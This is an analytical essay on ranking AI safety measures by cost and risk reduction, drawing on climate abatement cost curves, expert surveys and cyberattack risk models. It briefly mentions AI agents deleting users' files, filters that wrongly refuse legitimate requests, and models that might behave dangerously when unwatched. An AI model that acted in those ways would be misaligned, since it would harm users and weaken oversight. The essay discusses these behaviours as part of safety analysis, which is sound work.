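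Harms measured in dollars are easy to add up, but the total can combine very different harms. Anterola and colleagues estimated that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm if developers gave the public access to it. Many of their inputs were illustrative values they chose themselves. About 73 percent of the total came from common crimes such as phishing, which means tricking people into handing over passwords or money. California's AI safety law treats $1 billion of damage from a single incident as catastrophic, and most of the $67.9 billion comes from incidents far below that size. Ranking safety measures by the expected dollars of harm they prevent could easily favour phishing filters over protection for power stations.

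Deaths are harder to include. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues counted casualties, because converting them to dollars would add a number that people could dispute. They then found too little evidence to set even a minimum safety threshold. For AI that automates AI research, they measured the speed of AI progress instead of harm, because faster progress could worsen many risks without causing one particular kind of damage. They used a different unit for each of the three risks, although they had aimed to make companies' thresholds comparable.

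Expected harm is most useful to a developer or regulator comparing safeguards against frequent, costly misuse such as fraud. It can also cover rarer attacks, but then N and P are mostly guesses.

### Incidents and attack success rates

A simple count of incidents ignores their severity. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with an average loss of about $19,000. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which locked computers around the world and demanded ransoms, may have cost as much as $10 billion, but it would count as one incident, the same as a $19,000 fraud. The count also rises when more victims come forward, so a new reporting law could make a successful safeguard look like a failure. And it leaves out catastrophes that have never happened. A developer could still use incident counts to choose between two ways of preventing one common problem, such as an AI agent deleting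 its user's files.

Attack success rates are easy to collect. Testers try to get forbidden behaviour out of an AI system and report the share of attempts that work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that people often draw unsupported conclusions from these rates. They say that a comparison is sound if the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing and if each test measures its quantity accurately. Comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would break the first condition.

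AI testers can make a similar mistake with repeated attempts. Suppose an attack works 2 percent of the time and each try is independent. A tester who allows one try will report a success rate of about 2 percent, while one who allows 50 will report about 64 percent. The second condition fails if, for example, the program that judges the answers often mistakes harmless ones for dangerous ones.

Even accurate rates cannot be added together. Getting past a safeguard is only one step in an attack, so the rate affects P but doesn't account for how many people attack or how much damage they do. Halving it on a little-used translation tool does less good than halving it on a model that can plan a cyberattack. A developer can still use the rate to choose between two filters for the same product, as long as the testers use the same attacks, number of tries and judge for both.

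### A baseline for AI

Enkvist and colleagues took their baseline from official projections, and much of the abatement they counted came from avoiding projected growth. They expected annual emissions from power generation to rise from 9.4 billion tonnes in 2002 to 16.8 billion in 2030. Their measures would bring the 2030 figure down to 7.2 billion. The curve shows this as 9.6 billion tonnes of abatement, though emissions would be only 2.2 billion tonnes below the 2002 level. As with the national forest plans, a higher forecast would have left more to abate. But outside agencies made this forecast, and anyone will be able to compare it with recorded emissions in 2030.

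No agency publishes a comparable projection for AI risk. The closest is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The survey recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. It included 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons, but experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

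For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
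| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

This scale is also a rough conversion table. A loss of $50 billion fits no level. Level 5 starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death, a hundredth of the US government's figure. If AI raised cybercrime by 20 percent, the extra losses would reach $100 billion in a single year by Lukosiute and colleagues' estimate, so an expert could reasonably put them in the same category as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the entries at each level may not be equally bad.

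The experts rated each risk in two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices but add no new measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts. The average severity of every risk fell between the two, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale. In the first scenario, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. In the second, only five stayed above 10 percent, though all 24 stayed above 5. Four of the largest changes were these:

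| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Drop in points | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% | 10 | 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% | 10 | 59% |
| Misalignment (AI acting against human goals) | 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |

Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons for the larger drops: the experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, measures may already be under way, or the risks may have had further to fall. Their design cannot separate these reasons, so the drops alone don't show where safety work achieves most. The last column, calculated from the rounded percentages, shows how much the starting level matters. Dangerous capabilities fell by more points than misalignment, but both fell by slightly less than half.

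The shares do not show how tractable a risk is either. The study described the second scenario in one sentence, so an expert rating cyberattacks may have pictured strict laws while one rating misalignment pictured a little more research. The study provides a possible baseline, but no estimates of what individual measures would achieve or cost, which a curve would need. Because business as usual includes the safeguards developers already run, this baseline is better suited to ranking new measures than existing ones.

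The baseline is also going out of date quickly. When the experts finished in November 2025, no model had completed a test of hacking ability that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Two models released in April 2026 have since completed it. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten.

### When the size of the risk matters

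Luckily, a ranking can do without much of this information. Let *r* be the baseline risk, *f* the fraction of it that a measure removes and *c* the measure's cost. The measure removes *rf* of risk, so its value per dollar is

*rf* ÷ *c*

The height of a measure's block on a cost curve is *c* ÷ *rf*, the inverse of its risk reduction per dollar, where *c* is the measure's cost, *r* is the baseline risk and *f* is the fraction of that risk it removes. If the risk is 8 percent and a $4 million measure removes a quarter of it, the measure removes 2 percentage points at $2 million per point.

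Now take two measures against the same risk. The first is better value if

*rf*<sub>1</sub> ÷ *c*<sub>1</sub> > *rf*<sub>2</sub> ÷ *c*<sub>2</sub>

Both sides contain *r*, so it cancels, leaving *f*<sub>1</sub> ÷ *c*<sub>1</sub> > *f*<sub>2</sub> ÷ *c*<sub>2</sub>. Someone who puts the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 30 percent should rank the measures against it in the same order, provided they agree on the fractions and costs. They will disagree about how many of the measures are worth buying. (Estimating *f* is a separate problem, and the fractions for two measures do not simply add, because the second works on whatever risk the first leaves.)

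Across different risks, *r* does not cancel. Suppose A removes 10 percent of misuse risk and B removes 5 percent of misalignment risk, at the same cost. A comes first if

0.10 × *r*<sub>misuse</sub> > 0.05 × *r*<sub>misalignment</sub>

which means that misuse risk must be more than half of misalignment risk. If misuse risk is 4 percent and misalignment risk is 6 percent, A removes 0.4 points and B removes 0.3. If misalignment risk is 10 percent, B removes 0.5 points and moves ahead.

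The order depends only on the ratio between the two risks, so disagreements about the overall level of risk matter less than they seem to. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. These are far below their own experts' figures, but they are for a much worse catastrophe, such as one with 800 million deaths. Dividing every risk by 100 would make every measure 100 times more expensive per point of risk reduction but would not change the order.

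With the Delphi figures for weapons and cyberattacks (21 percent) and misalignment (17 percent), the ratio is about 1.2, well above one half, so A comes first, as it does with the figures for pragmatic mitigations. But this ranking assumes that the two catastrophes are equally bad, and the top level of the scale covers everything from a million deaths to a threat to humanity's existence. If a typical misalignment catastrophe were three times as bad as a typical misuse one, misuse would have to be at least 1.5 times as likely for A to stay first. The ratio of 1.2 is below that, so B would come first.

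An analyst who isn't sure of the ratio can publish the value at which the order changes, here one half, and let readers judge whether the ratio is higher or lower. If that value falls within the range that informed people find plausible, the chart should show two rankings, one for each risk. There is also an error if the blocks for one risk add up to more than the risk itself, because measures can't remove 30 percentage points from a 20 percent risk.

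All of this assumes that the analyst knows which risk each measure reduces. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, collected 831 measures from 13 published frameworks, four of which do not link their measures to risks. Some measures also act on several risks. Security that stops thieves from copying a model, for example, might reduce both misuse and dangerous competition. For such measures, the analyst has to multiply *r* by *f* for each risk, add the results and divide by the cost, so the analyst again needs to know how the risks compare.

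## Counting costs, and the claim that some measures pay for themselves

After choosing a unit and a baseline, the analyst has to work out what each measure costs. In climate policy, the longest argument about costs has been over negative ones, where a measure is said to save more money than it costs. Some AI researchers now claim that some safety work also pays for itself, by making products better.

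### The arguments for and against negative costs

The argument that some measures have negative costs is that they save more money than they cost. The efficient refrigerator in Meier and Rosenfeld's example costs $60 more than the standard model and saves $32 of electricity a year, so it pays for itself in less than two years. If shoppers keep buying the standard model, something besides the price must be putting them off the efficient one.

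*Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) lists the popular explanations. One is split incentives. A landlord who pays for insulation gets nothing back if the tenant pays the heating bill, and the tenant has little reason to improve somebody else's house. Buyers may also not know how much energy an appliance uses, be unable to borrow, or give little thought to future bills. If these explanations are right, the savings are real, and a government can obtain them by removing the obstacle.

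The case against the claim that some measures pay for themselves is that firms and households look for ways to save money, yet they haven't adopted these measures. The measures therefore probably don't save money, and the analyst has missed a cost or exaggerated a saving.

Gayer (2009), in *The EPA Tackles Greenhouse Gas*, wrote that McKinsey's negative costs violated "the basic principles of economics". Gayer, then at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, offered four possible explanations for them:

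- The estimates are wrong, since it is hard to forecast fuel prices and how people will use a machine.
- They are incomplete. An efficient commercial washing machine might hold fewer clothes or clean them less well.
- The analysts used a lower discount rate than firms do, which makes distant savings look more valuable.
- Firms really are irrational or ignorant.

Gayer doubted that firms were irrational. If they were, outside analysts would have to know more about making profits than the firms did, and the firms would have to keep ignoring the savings after the analysts had published them. He also wondered why the analysts didn't collect the money themselves.

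The discount rate explains some cases better than others. Spending $60 to save $32 a year for ten years is worthwhile unless the buyer demands a return of more than 50 percent a year. Wall insulation that takes 15 years to repay its cost and lasts 25 is no longer worthwhile if the buyer demands just 5 percent.

Both sides accept that people leave the measures unused, but they disagree about whether the obstacle is itself a cost. In the landlord and tenant case, insulating the house takes no more labour or material than the analyst counted, and a building code or a different lease could solve the problem. In the washing machine case, a law requiring the efficient model would leave the firm with dirtier clothes. Many obstacles fall in between. Households spend time finding a reliable builder, which is a real cost, but a government list of approved builders could reduce it.

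Analysts can leave out benefits too, so counting the missing items doesn't always raise a measure's cost. At the National Research Council workshop, Sathaye pointed out that efficient industrial equipment can also reduce waste and maintenance, and that counting these benefits can change the order of the measures as well as their cost.

### The exchange of December 2009

When Gayer's article appeared, the US Environmental Protection Agency had just declared greenhouse gases a threat to public health, which allowed it to regulate them. Congress was considering a cap-and-trade law, under which the government would limit total emissions and firms would trade permits. The economist Paul Krugman had argued that such a law was affordable and had linked to McKinsey's work.

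Within two days, four prominent economics writers had responded. Brad DeLong observed that businesses regularly pay McKinsey to find "$100 bills lying on their sidewalks", so a competent economist should take its findings seriously. Ryan Avent compared Gayer to someone in 2005 who dismissed warnings about house prices because economic theory ruled out a bubble. Ezra Klein, quoted in The New Republic's *Is There An Environmental Free Lunch*, compared him to a driver who comes to a road that isn't on the map and decides that the road is wrong. Krugman, in *Energy gaps* (2009), said that many economists besides McKinsey had found people passing up savings on energy, though he acknowledged questions about how to interpret this. Grist's *Economics as pathology* (2009) added that some businesses make their living by helping others save energy, which would be impossible if everyone already did so.

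In a second Brookings article on 30 December, Gayer replied to DeLong that firms do pay consultants to find savings, but that McKinsey's estimates excluded the cost of finding them. He suggested that the curve might never have gone below zero if McKinsey had included consultants' fees. DeLong's example supports both sides, since the fees are a real cost but firms would not pay them if there were no savings to find.

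Gayer cared more about what governments would do with the figures. He supported a carbon tax or a cap because each firm would look for its own cheapest way to cut emissions. If firms were irrational enough to pass up savings, nobody could rely on them to respond sensibly to a carbon price either. Regulators might then choose the equipment themselves. Gayer feared that the agency would use negative costs to justify prescriptive rules of this kind, which he expected to cost more than a tax or a cap.

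The New Republic argued that this underrated the effect of a price. Busy executives might walk past a $20 bill but stop for a $100 one, and a national carbon market would make them give energy more attention. Jaccard worried that the same negative costs would persuade governments that they needed no compulsory policies. A negative cost is compatible with either policy, because it doesn't explain why people haven't adopted the measure.

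Rich Richels of the Electric Power Research Institute was impatient with this argument. He told the National Research Council workshop that climate targets had become so demanding that it no longer mattered much how many measures paid for themselves, and that governments should ask whether cutting emissions was worth the cost. But ranking measures requires knowing whether each one pays for itself, and none of the writers in 2009 had tested this for any measure.

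### The Michigan experiment

Fowlie and colleagues tested the most familiar measure said to pay for itself, making homes more energy efficient. They studied the Weatherization Assistance Program, through which the US government has insulated, sealed and re-equipped more than 7 million low-income homes since 1976, at no charge to the households. The program funds only energy measures whose savings are predicted by an engineering model to exceed their cost, so all of them would have a negative cost on a cost curve.

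Because the researchers could not order anyone to take part, they randomly chose about a quarter of some 30,000 eligible Michigan households and encouraged them to apply, with almost 7,000 home visits, more than 32,000 phone calls and help with the forms. About 6 percent of these households had their homes weatherised, compared with less than 1 percent of the rest. The researchers compared average energy use in the two groups and attributed the difference to the extra weatherised homes. For example, if 5 more homes in every 100 take part and average use across the group falls by 1 percent, those 5 homes have cut their use by an average of about 20 percent.

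| | Engineering model | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Savings per home per year | $653 | $232 |
| Annual return if the household had paid, over 16 years | about 12% | −2.3% |

The work cost about $4,600 per home, roughly twice what it saved. The model's projected energy savings were about 2.5 times the actual savings in the 2015 working paper by Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, and more than three times in the 2018 version. Even with the benefits of lower pollution included, the return to society was −7.8 percent a year, partly because some of what a household saves on its bill is money for pipes and power lines that other customers then have to pay. The most plausible cost per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided was about $200, when the US government valued a tonne at about $38.

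The team sent surveyors to measure the temperature in several hundred homes and found no significant difference. This does not support the common explanation that savings disappoint because people turn up the heating once it becomes cheaper.

Fowlie and colleagues conclude that, for home improvements at least, there may be little efficiency gap to explain, because people rarely make investments with low returns. This fits homeowners who would have to pay, but it doesn't explain why so few of the Michigan households accepted free work, since even $232 a year is worth having at no charge. Lack of money can't explain it either, and after so many visits and calls, ignorance can explain only part of it. That leaves inattention, distrust, or the trouble of filling in forms and having builders in the house. Such trouble is a hidden cost that neither the engineering model nor the measured savings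 include.

### Replies to the Michigan study

In *Getting It Right* (2015), the Department of Energy disputed the findings. It said the study had included the cost of health and safety work, such as removing asbestos, which nobody expected to save energy. It also said the study had assumed constant energy prices and had examined homes with unusually low energy bills during a hurried economic stimulus. The department's own evaluation found that in more normal times the program saved $1.40 in energy for every dollar spent, and that total benefits were about $4 per dollar when health and safety were included.

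The department gave enough figures to test these objections. It put the Michigan savings at $2,949 per home over 16 years, at a 3 percent discount rate, against costs of $4,581, or 64 cents of savings per dollar spent. Allowing for rising energy prices adds about 10 percent to the savings, and leaving out health and safety spending takes about 15 percent off the costs. Together these changes raise the return to 83 cents per dollar, which is still a loss. The program makes a profit only if the department is also right that the Michigan homes were untypical. It estimated that savings would be about 60 percent higher in homes with average bills, if those homes also cut their energy use by 20 percent, which would raise the return to about $1.33. Much of the dispute about whether the program pays for itself is therefore about which homes to count.

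E2e, the research group behind the Michigan study, was not persuaded. It wrote in *Are the Benefits to the Weatherization Assistance Program's Energy Efficiency Investments* that the department had released 36 documents totalling 4,446 pages and had not tried to evaluate statistical significance. E2e read the department's own findings as showing that costs were well above energy savings, and that most of the claimed benefits came from health and safety effects whose value had been poorly estimated.

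Nadel, who directs the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, objected to the headline figure of 30,000 households. More than 20,000 of them were in the comparison group, and the researchers obtained data on only 436 weatherised homes from the experiment. In his view this was too few, so the researchers added 1,473 homes from outside the random trial. A small sample makes the result less certain but doesn't explain the low savings. Across the larger, non-random set of homes, Fowlie and colleagues found that weatherisation cut energy use by 8 to 10 percent, about half the effect in the experiment.

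*Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs* (Christensen, Francisco and colleagues, 2021) later examined why homes in the same national program fell short of their projected savings. It used bills from more than 9,800 Illinois homes and found that the average home achieved 51 percent of its projected savings. It cites earlier studies with figures from 38 to 73 percent.

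The Illinois engineering model ranked the measures for each house much as Meier had, but it did not use the household's past energy bills. Christensen and colleagues estimate that errors in the model explain up to 41 percent of the shortfall in savings, largely because it overestimated the savings from wall insulation. If every contractor had worked as well as the top 5 percent, the shortfall would have been up to 43 percent smaller. Warmer homes explained at most about 6 percent. These causes may overlap.

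A measure that saves less energy also avoids less carbon, so the effect on a cost curve is larger than it looks. The table shows both shortfalls for the invented town's insulation, which costs €500,000 a year.

| Share of projected savings achieved | Savings per year | Tonnes avoided | Net cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | €800,000 | 10,000 | −€30 |
| 51%, as in Illinois | €408,000 | 5,100 | €18 |
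| 30%, as in Michigan | €240,000 | 3,000 | €87 |

With the Illinois result, insulation still ranks just ahead of wind power, which costs €20 a tonne, but with the Michigan result it ranks last, behind carbon capture at €50.

### The costless 16 percent

Kotchen, Rising and Wagner (2023), in *The costs of "costless" climate mitigation*, examined how much such measures affect global estimates. They compared two sets of figures for 2030. One came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science panel, which built up its estimate from 43 kinds of activity using 175 sources. The other came from DICE, FUND and PAGE, three top-down economic models that governments have used to estimate climate damages.

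| Possible cut in 2030 emissions | IPCC | Average of the three models |
|---|---|---|
| At costs up to $50 a tonne | 43% | 26% |
| At zero or negative cost | 16% | none |
| At costs from $0 to $50 | 27% | 26% |

Nearly all of the disagreement between engineers and economists is about the measures counted as costing nothing. They came close to agreeing on the measures that cost money, though they used very different methods. McKinsey's 2009 curve also had about 16 percent of emissions in the costless category.

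The three economic models, like Nordhaus's survey, include profitable cuts in the baseline, on the assumption that people would make them anyway. The IPCC counts the money people spend and save but leaves out obstacles such as a driver's preference for a familiar petrol car. It acknowledges these obstacles elsewhere, but Kotchen and colleagues complain that it doesn't mention this omission when it states with "high confidence" what the world could achieve by 2030.

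They think both sides may be wrong. Studies of particular programs, like the one in Michigan, often find that costs were higher than engineers had projected, while studies of broader environmental and climate policies often find that costs were lower than economists had predicted. They suggest that bottom-up estimates may often need to be raised and top-down estimates lowered. The estimates don't divide perfectly between the two sides, because six models that represent energy systems in more detail gave figures closer to the IPCC's than to the economists'.

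Some researchers took the article as an attack on the IPCC. Kotchen (2024), in *Accurately interpreting IPCC assessments*, replied that he and his co-authors had not intended one and agreed with their critics that the economic models needed regular updating. Wagner (2024), one of those co-authors, defended the engineers more warmly in *What counts as climate mitigation costs*. He described the obstacles as barriers for policy to overcome and said McKinsey and the IPCC were right to point to the large potential behind them.

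So the evidence does not support setting every negative cost to zero, and it gives no single correction that would fit every measure. An analyst who finds a negative cost should ask why nobody has taken the measure. If the answer is a hidden cost, it belongs in the height of the block. If it is a barrier that a government could remove, the block should be the policy that removes it, as in Brown's policy supply curves. If people are about to take the measure anyway, it belongs in the baseline. (Negative costs also upset the arithmetic of the ranking, even when they are real.)

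### What a safeguard costs a developer

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's chatbot answers 10 billion requests a year and each answer costs one cent in computing. The company is considering an output filter that would check every answer.

| Cost | Calculation | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 5% added to a $100 million bill | $5 million |
| Staff | 10 people at $500,000 each | $5 million |
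| Delay | Two weeks' lost profit of $10 million, spread over two years | $5 million |
| Wrongly refused requests | 20 million refusals at 50 cents of lost business each | $10 million |
| Total | | $25 million |

The company expects the filter to save it $15 million a year in lawsuits and in dealing with abusive customers. If its analyst counts only computing and staff costs, the filter appears to make a profit of $5 million. When all four costs are counted, the filter loses $10 million. The largest of these costs comes from the filter's mistakes, even though it is wrong about only one request in 500.

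The computing cost is the easiest to find, because it appears on a bill. Salaries are easy to look up, but they may understate the cost of staff. If the company can't hire more people with the right skills, the real cost is the value of what the staff assigned to the measure would otherwise have built. Estimating the cost of a delay requires forecasting sales and what competitors will do in the meantime.

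Staff can count wrong refusals by reading a sample of blocked answers, but the cost of each refusal is harder to estimate. A customer might reword the question and get an answer, or might cancel a subscription. The filter in the example exactly breaks even if refusals cost the company nothing, so the sign of its cost depends entirely on a number the company would probably have to guess. A government would also count the harm to the customer, who may have needed the answer.

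Developers can run experiments more easily than the Michigan researchers could. Without going door to door, they can switch on a filter for a random half of their users and compare the two groups' cancellations, complaints and computing bills a month later. This would give them good estimates of some costs before they committed to the measure. It would not help them estimate the cost of delaying a release, because a company can't release the same model both early and late.

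Outsiders should still ask who did the calculation. Fowlie and colleagues mention hundreds of evaluations of energy programs, often commissioned by organisations with a stake in the result, such as utilities that face penalties if their programs fall short. A company that sells filters also has a reason to make them look cheap. A developer fighting a proposed rule has a reason to make compliance look expensive. Studies cited by Kotchen and colleagues suggest that people often overestimate the cost of broad regulations beforehand.

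For existing safeguards, the simplest check is to compare the projected costs with the actual ones a year later. If the actual costs are consistently higher, the analyst is probably leaving something out.

### Safety work that improves the product

AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for whatever a developer gives up to make its system safer, whether money, time or performance. A negative alignment tax would mean the safer system is also the better product, so the developer gains by building it.

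There is at least one good example of a safety measure that pays for itself. In 2022 OpenAI trained versions of its language model GPT-3 on people's ratings of their answers, a technique that came partly from research on making AI follow human intentions. The raters preferred the answers of a small trained version to those of the original model, which was more than a hundred times larger. A developer that wanted only to sell a chatbot would have had good reason to use the technique.

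To call such work a negative-cost safety measure is to claim both that it earns more than it costs and that it reduces risk. Insulation saves money and avoids carbon emissions for the same reason, which is that the household burns less fuel. Customers pay for an AI model that follows instructions and is pleasant to use, but that model may be no less likely to behave dangerously when it has more power or when nobody is watching. An analyst therefore has to estimate the reduction in risk separately rather than infer it from sales.

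If both parts are true, Gayer's question applies here too: why hasn't a developer already done the work? Often one has, or soon will, and then the work belongs in the baseline with everything else companies would do for profit. The three economic models treat all profitable emissions cuts this way. Including the work on the chart as well would credit a donor or a law with safety that the market would have provided anyway.

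Ignoring the baseline can make a measure look much better than it is. Suppose a technique costs $10 million to develop, adds $14 million to a company's profits and removes one unit of risk. A chart that ignores the baseline would show one unit at −$4 million, probably the best block on the chart. But if there is a 90 percent chance that the company will develop the technique in time anyway, a donor who spends $1 million to make sure that it does removes only a tenth of a unit on average, at $10 million per unit. This may still be a good use of money, but the block is much narrower and sits above the axis.

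Contrary to the economists' assumption, companies may also leave profitable research undone. A small company may not be able to afford research that takes five years to pay off. Competitors benefit when a company publishes a technique, so each company may wait for another to fund the work, even if it would be profitable for the industry as a whole. This resembles the problem between landlord and tenant, and an outside funder can solve it by paying for the research and giving the results away. A developer's managers may also be busy with something else.

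The analyst should therefore write down, for each measure with a negative cost, what is stopping the developer and how likely the developer is to act without help. The analyst can do this roughly with present evidence by checking whether companies already fund similar work. If several large developers have looked at a supposedly profitable safeguard and turned it down, the estimate has probably left out a cost. The low uptake of free insulation among the Michigan households suggested the same problem.

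### Variation within a measure

Each block has a flat top, which implies that every tonne in it costs the same to abate. At the National Research Council workshop, Jaccard listed this among the faults of the usual curves, because a technology rarely costs as much for the first 20 percent of users as for the last 20 percent.

The Illinois study measured how much costs can vary within a single bar of the curve. Christensen and colleagues put the cost per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided at $7.65 for the average home and −$39.40 for the best quarter of homes. Each dollar spent returned about $1.55 in energy benefits in the best quarter and 45 cents in the worst. The net loss averaged $325 per home, but the program would have made a net gain if it had skipped the worst tenth of homes.

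So a measure can have a positive average cost and still include plenty of work that pays for itself. Both sides in 2009 could have found houses that supported their view.

A program gains from this only if it can tell in advance which houses are good candidates for the work. In *Energy Efficiency Can Deliver for Climate Policy*, Christensen, Francisco and colleagues (2024) used the results of earlier jobs to predict savings more accurately than the engineering models did. Using those predictions to choose the work raised the benefits from 93 cents to $1.23 per dollar spent.

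AI safeguards probably vary even more. A chatbot that suggests recipes and an agent that changes the code of a new AI model may run on the same system, but a mistake by the agent could do far more harm. Developers could reserve their most expensive safeguards for tasks like the agent's. They might have a slower but more thoroughly tested model do the work, or have several other models check each step.

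Suppose a safeguard makes a task 100 times as expensive. Using it on every task would raise a $100 million computing bill to $10 billion, which no company would accept while its competitors did without the safeguard. Using it on one task in a thousand would add about 10 percent to the bill. Suppose also that those few tasks carry eight of the ten units of total risk, and that the safeguard halves the risk wherever it is used.

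| Where the developer uses it | Extra cost | Risk removed | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | $9.9 billion | 5 units | $1.98 billion |
| Riskiest 0.1% | $9.9 million | 4 units | $2.5 million |
| The other 99.9% | $9.89 billion | 1 unit | $9.89 billion |

Drawn as a single block, this safeguard would cost $1.98 billion per unit, and nobody would buy it. Splitting it into two blocks moves the useful part far to the left, among the cheaper measures, and takes the rest off the chart.

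These numbers depend on the developer knowing which tasks are dangerous, but the result holds up under moderate errors. If the developer overlooks half of the dangerous tasks, the cost rises only to about $5 million per unit. If it covers ten times as many tasks as a precaution, without catching any more of the risk, the cost rises to about $25 million per unit and the computing bill almost doubles. It would be more serious if the danger weren't concentrated in a few recognisable tasks. For example, someone planning an attack could split it into many ordinary-looking requests.

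Developers can make the sorting easier by arranging the work so that few tasks are dangerous. Companies already give only a few employees access to the bank account and make everyone else send a request. An AI company could similarly allow only a few closely checked agents to change its security systems or train new models.

The Illinois researchers could learn which houses to choose because they had energy bills from thousands of completed jobs. AI developers can build a similar record of common failures, such as agents deleting files, but they have no such record for catastrophes and would have to judge which tasks could lead to one. Even so, an analyst can split a block wherever there is good reason to think the risk is uneven, and give a separate cost for each part.

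## Estimating how much risk each AI safety measure removes

If an analyst doubles the true value of *f*, the fraction of a risk that a measure removes, the measure's block will be twice as wide and half as tall as it should be. The engineers in Michigan overestimated the effect of insulation by at least that much, and researchers discovered the error from energy bills. The chance of an AI catastrophe can't be measured that way, so analysts have to estimate *f* less directly.

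### Modelling an attack step by step

One approach is to describe how the harm would come about and put a number on each step. SaferAI, a research organisation, set out a procedure for this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They looked for realistic attacks that had been common in the past and that AI was likely to make worse. For each kind, they calculated the expected damage per year as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm if it does. They split N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes.

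Murray and colleagues modelled the chance of success in the most detail. They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to others. They assumed that an attacker has to succeed at every step, so the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances for each step, given that the attacker has completed the step before.

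Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 criminal groups each try five times a year to lock a company's files and demand a ransom. Each successful attack causes $2 million in damage. The companies are considering stricter login checks.

| | Without the checks | With the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 40% | 30% |
| Taking over other machines | 50% | 50% |
| Locking the files | 50% | 50% |
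| Whole attack | 10% | 7.5% |
| Expected damage per year | $200 million | $150 million |

The checks remove a quarter of the damage, and would still do so if there were 2,000 criminal groups or if each attack cost $50,000, because those numbers multiply both columns equally. An analyst can therefore estimate *f* from the one step that a defence changes, even if the rest of the model is mostly guesswork.

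This works only for a step that every attacker has to take. If attackers can get in either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is

P(either) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

If each of the two routes has a 30 percent chance of working, attackers get in 51 percent of the time. Training that halves the chance of tricking an employee lowers this to 40.5 percent, so it removes only about a fifth of the total risk.

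### Where the probabilities come from

Companies and police forces have some records of past attacks, which Murray and colleagues used to estimate the damage attackers would do without AI. To estimate what AI adds, they relied on experts and two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from schemes that pay people to find them.

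The experts imagined an AI model that can reliably do a particular task and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. They then estimated, for example, the chance that a criminal group with full access to this model could write the malware it needs. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those limits. They could revise their answers after a discussion led by skilled forecasters. A computer simulation then repeatedly drew values from these ranges to produce a range for the total damage.

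This process is slow. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, had ten factors with five tasks each, so every expert had to make 50 sets of estimates. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached agreed to take part. Human experts made estimates only for this scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented cybersecurity experts, and a human expert looked through the results for implausible values.

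The team could compare human experts with AI-simulated ones on the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates differed by only 6 percent on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower, and the human experts sometimes expected AI to increase the total risk by more than ten times as much as the simulated experts did. Comparisons across the nine scenarios should therefore use only the simulated figures, because using the human figures for small-company ransomware would make defences against that crime look better than they are.

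The simulated experts expected the AI models of autumn 2025 to raise the risk in seven scenarios but lower it in two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason they gave for the lower risk was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts had also given narrower ranges than those in the no-AI baseline, which pulled down the averages, so at least part of the apparent benefit comes from the method. The human experts made mistakes too. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task, however hard it was.

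SaferAI tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. The researchers secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities in a risk model before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging for baseline estimates, which the reviewer could check against experience of real attacks, but less so for estimates of the effects of AI models that nobody has used yet.

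### From attacks to defences

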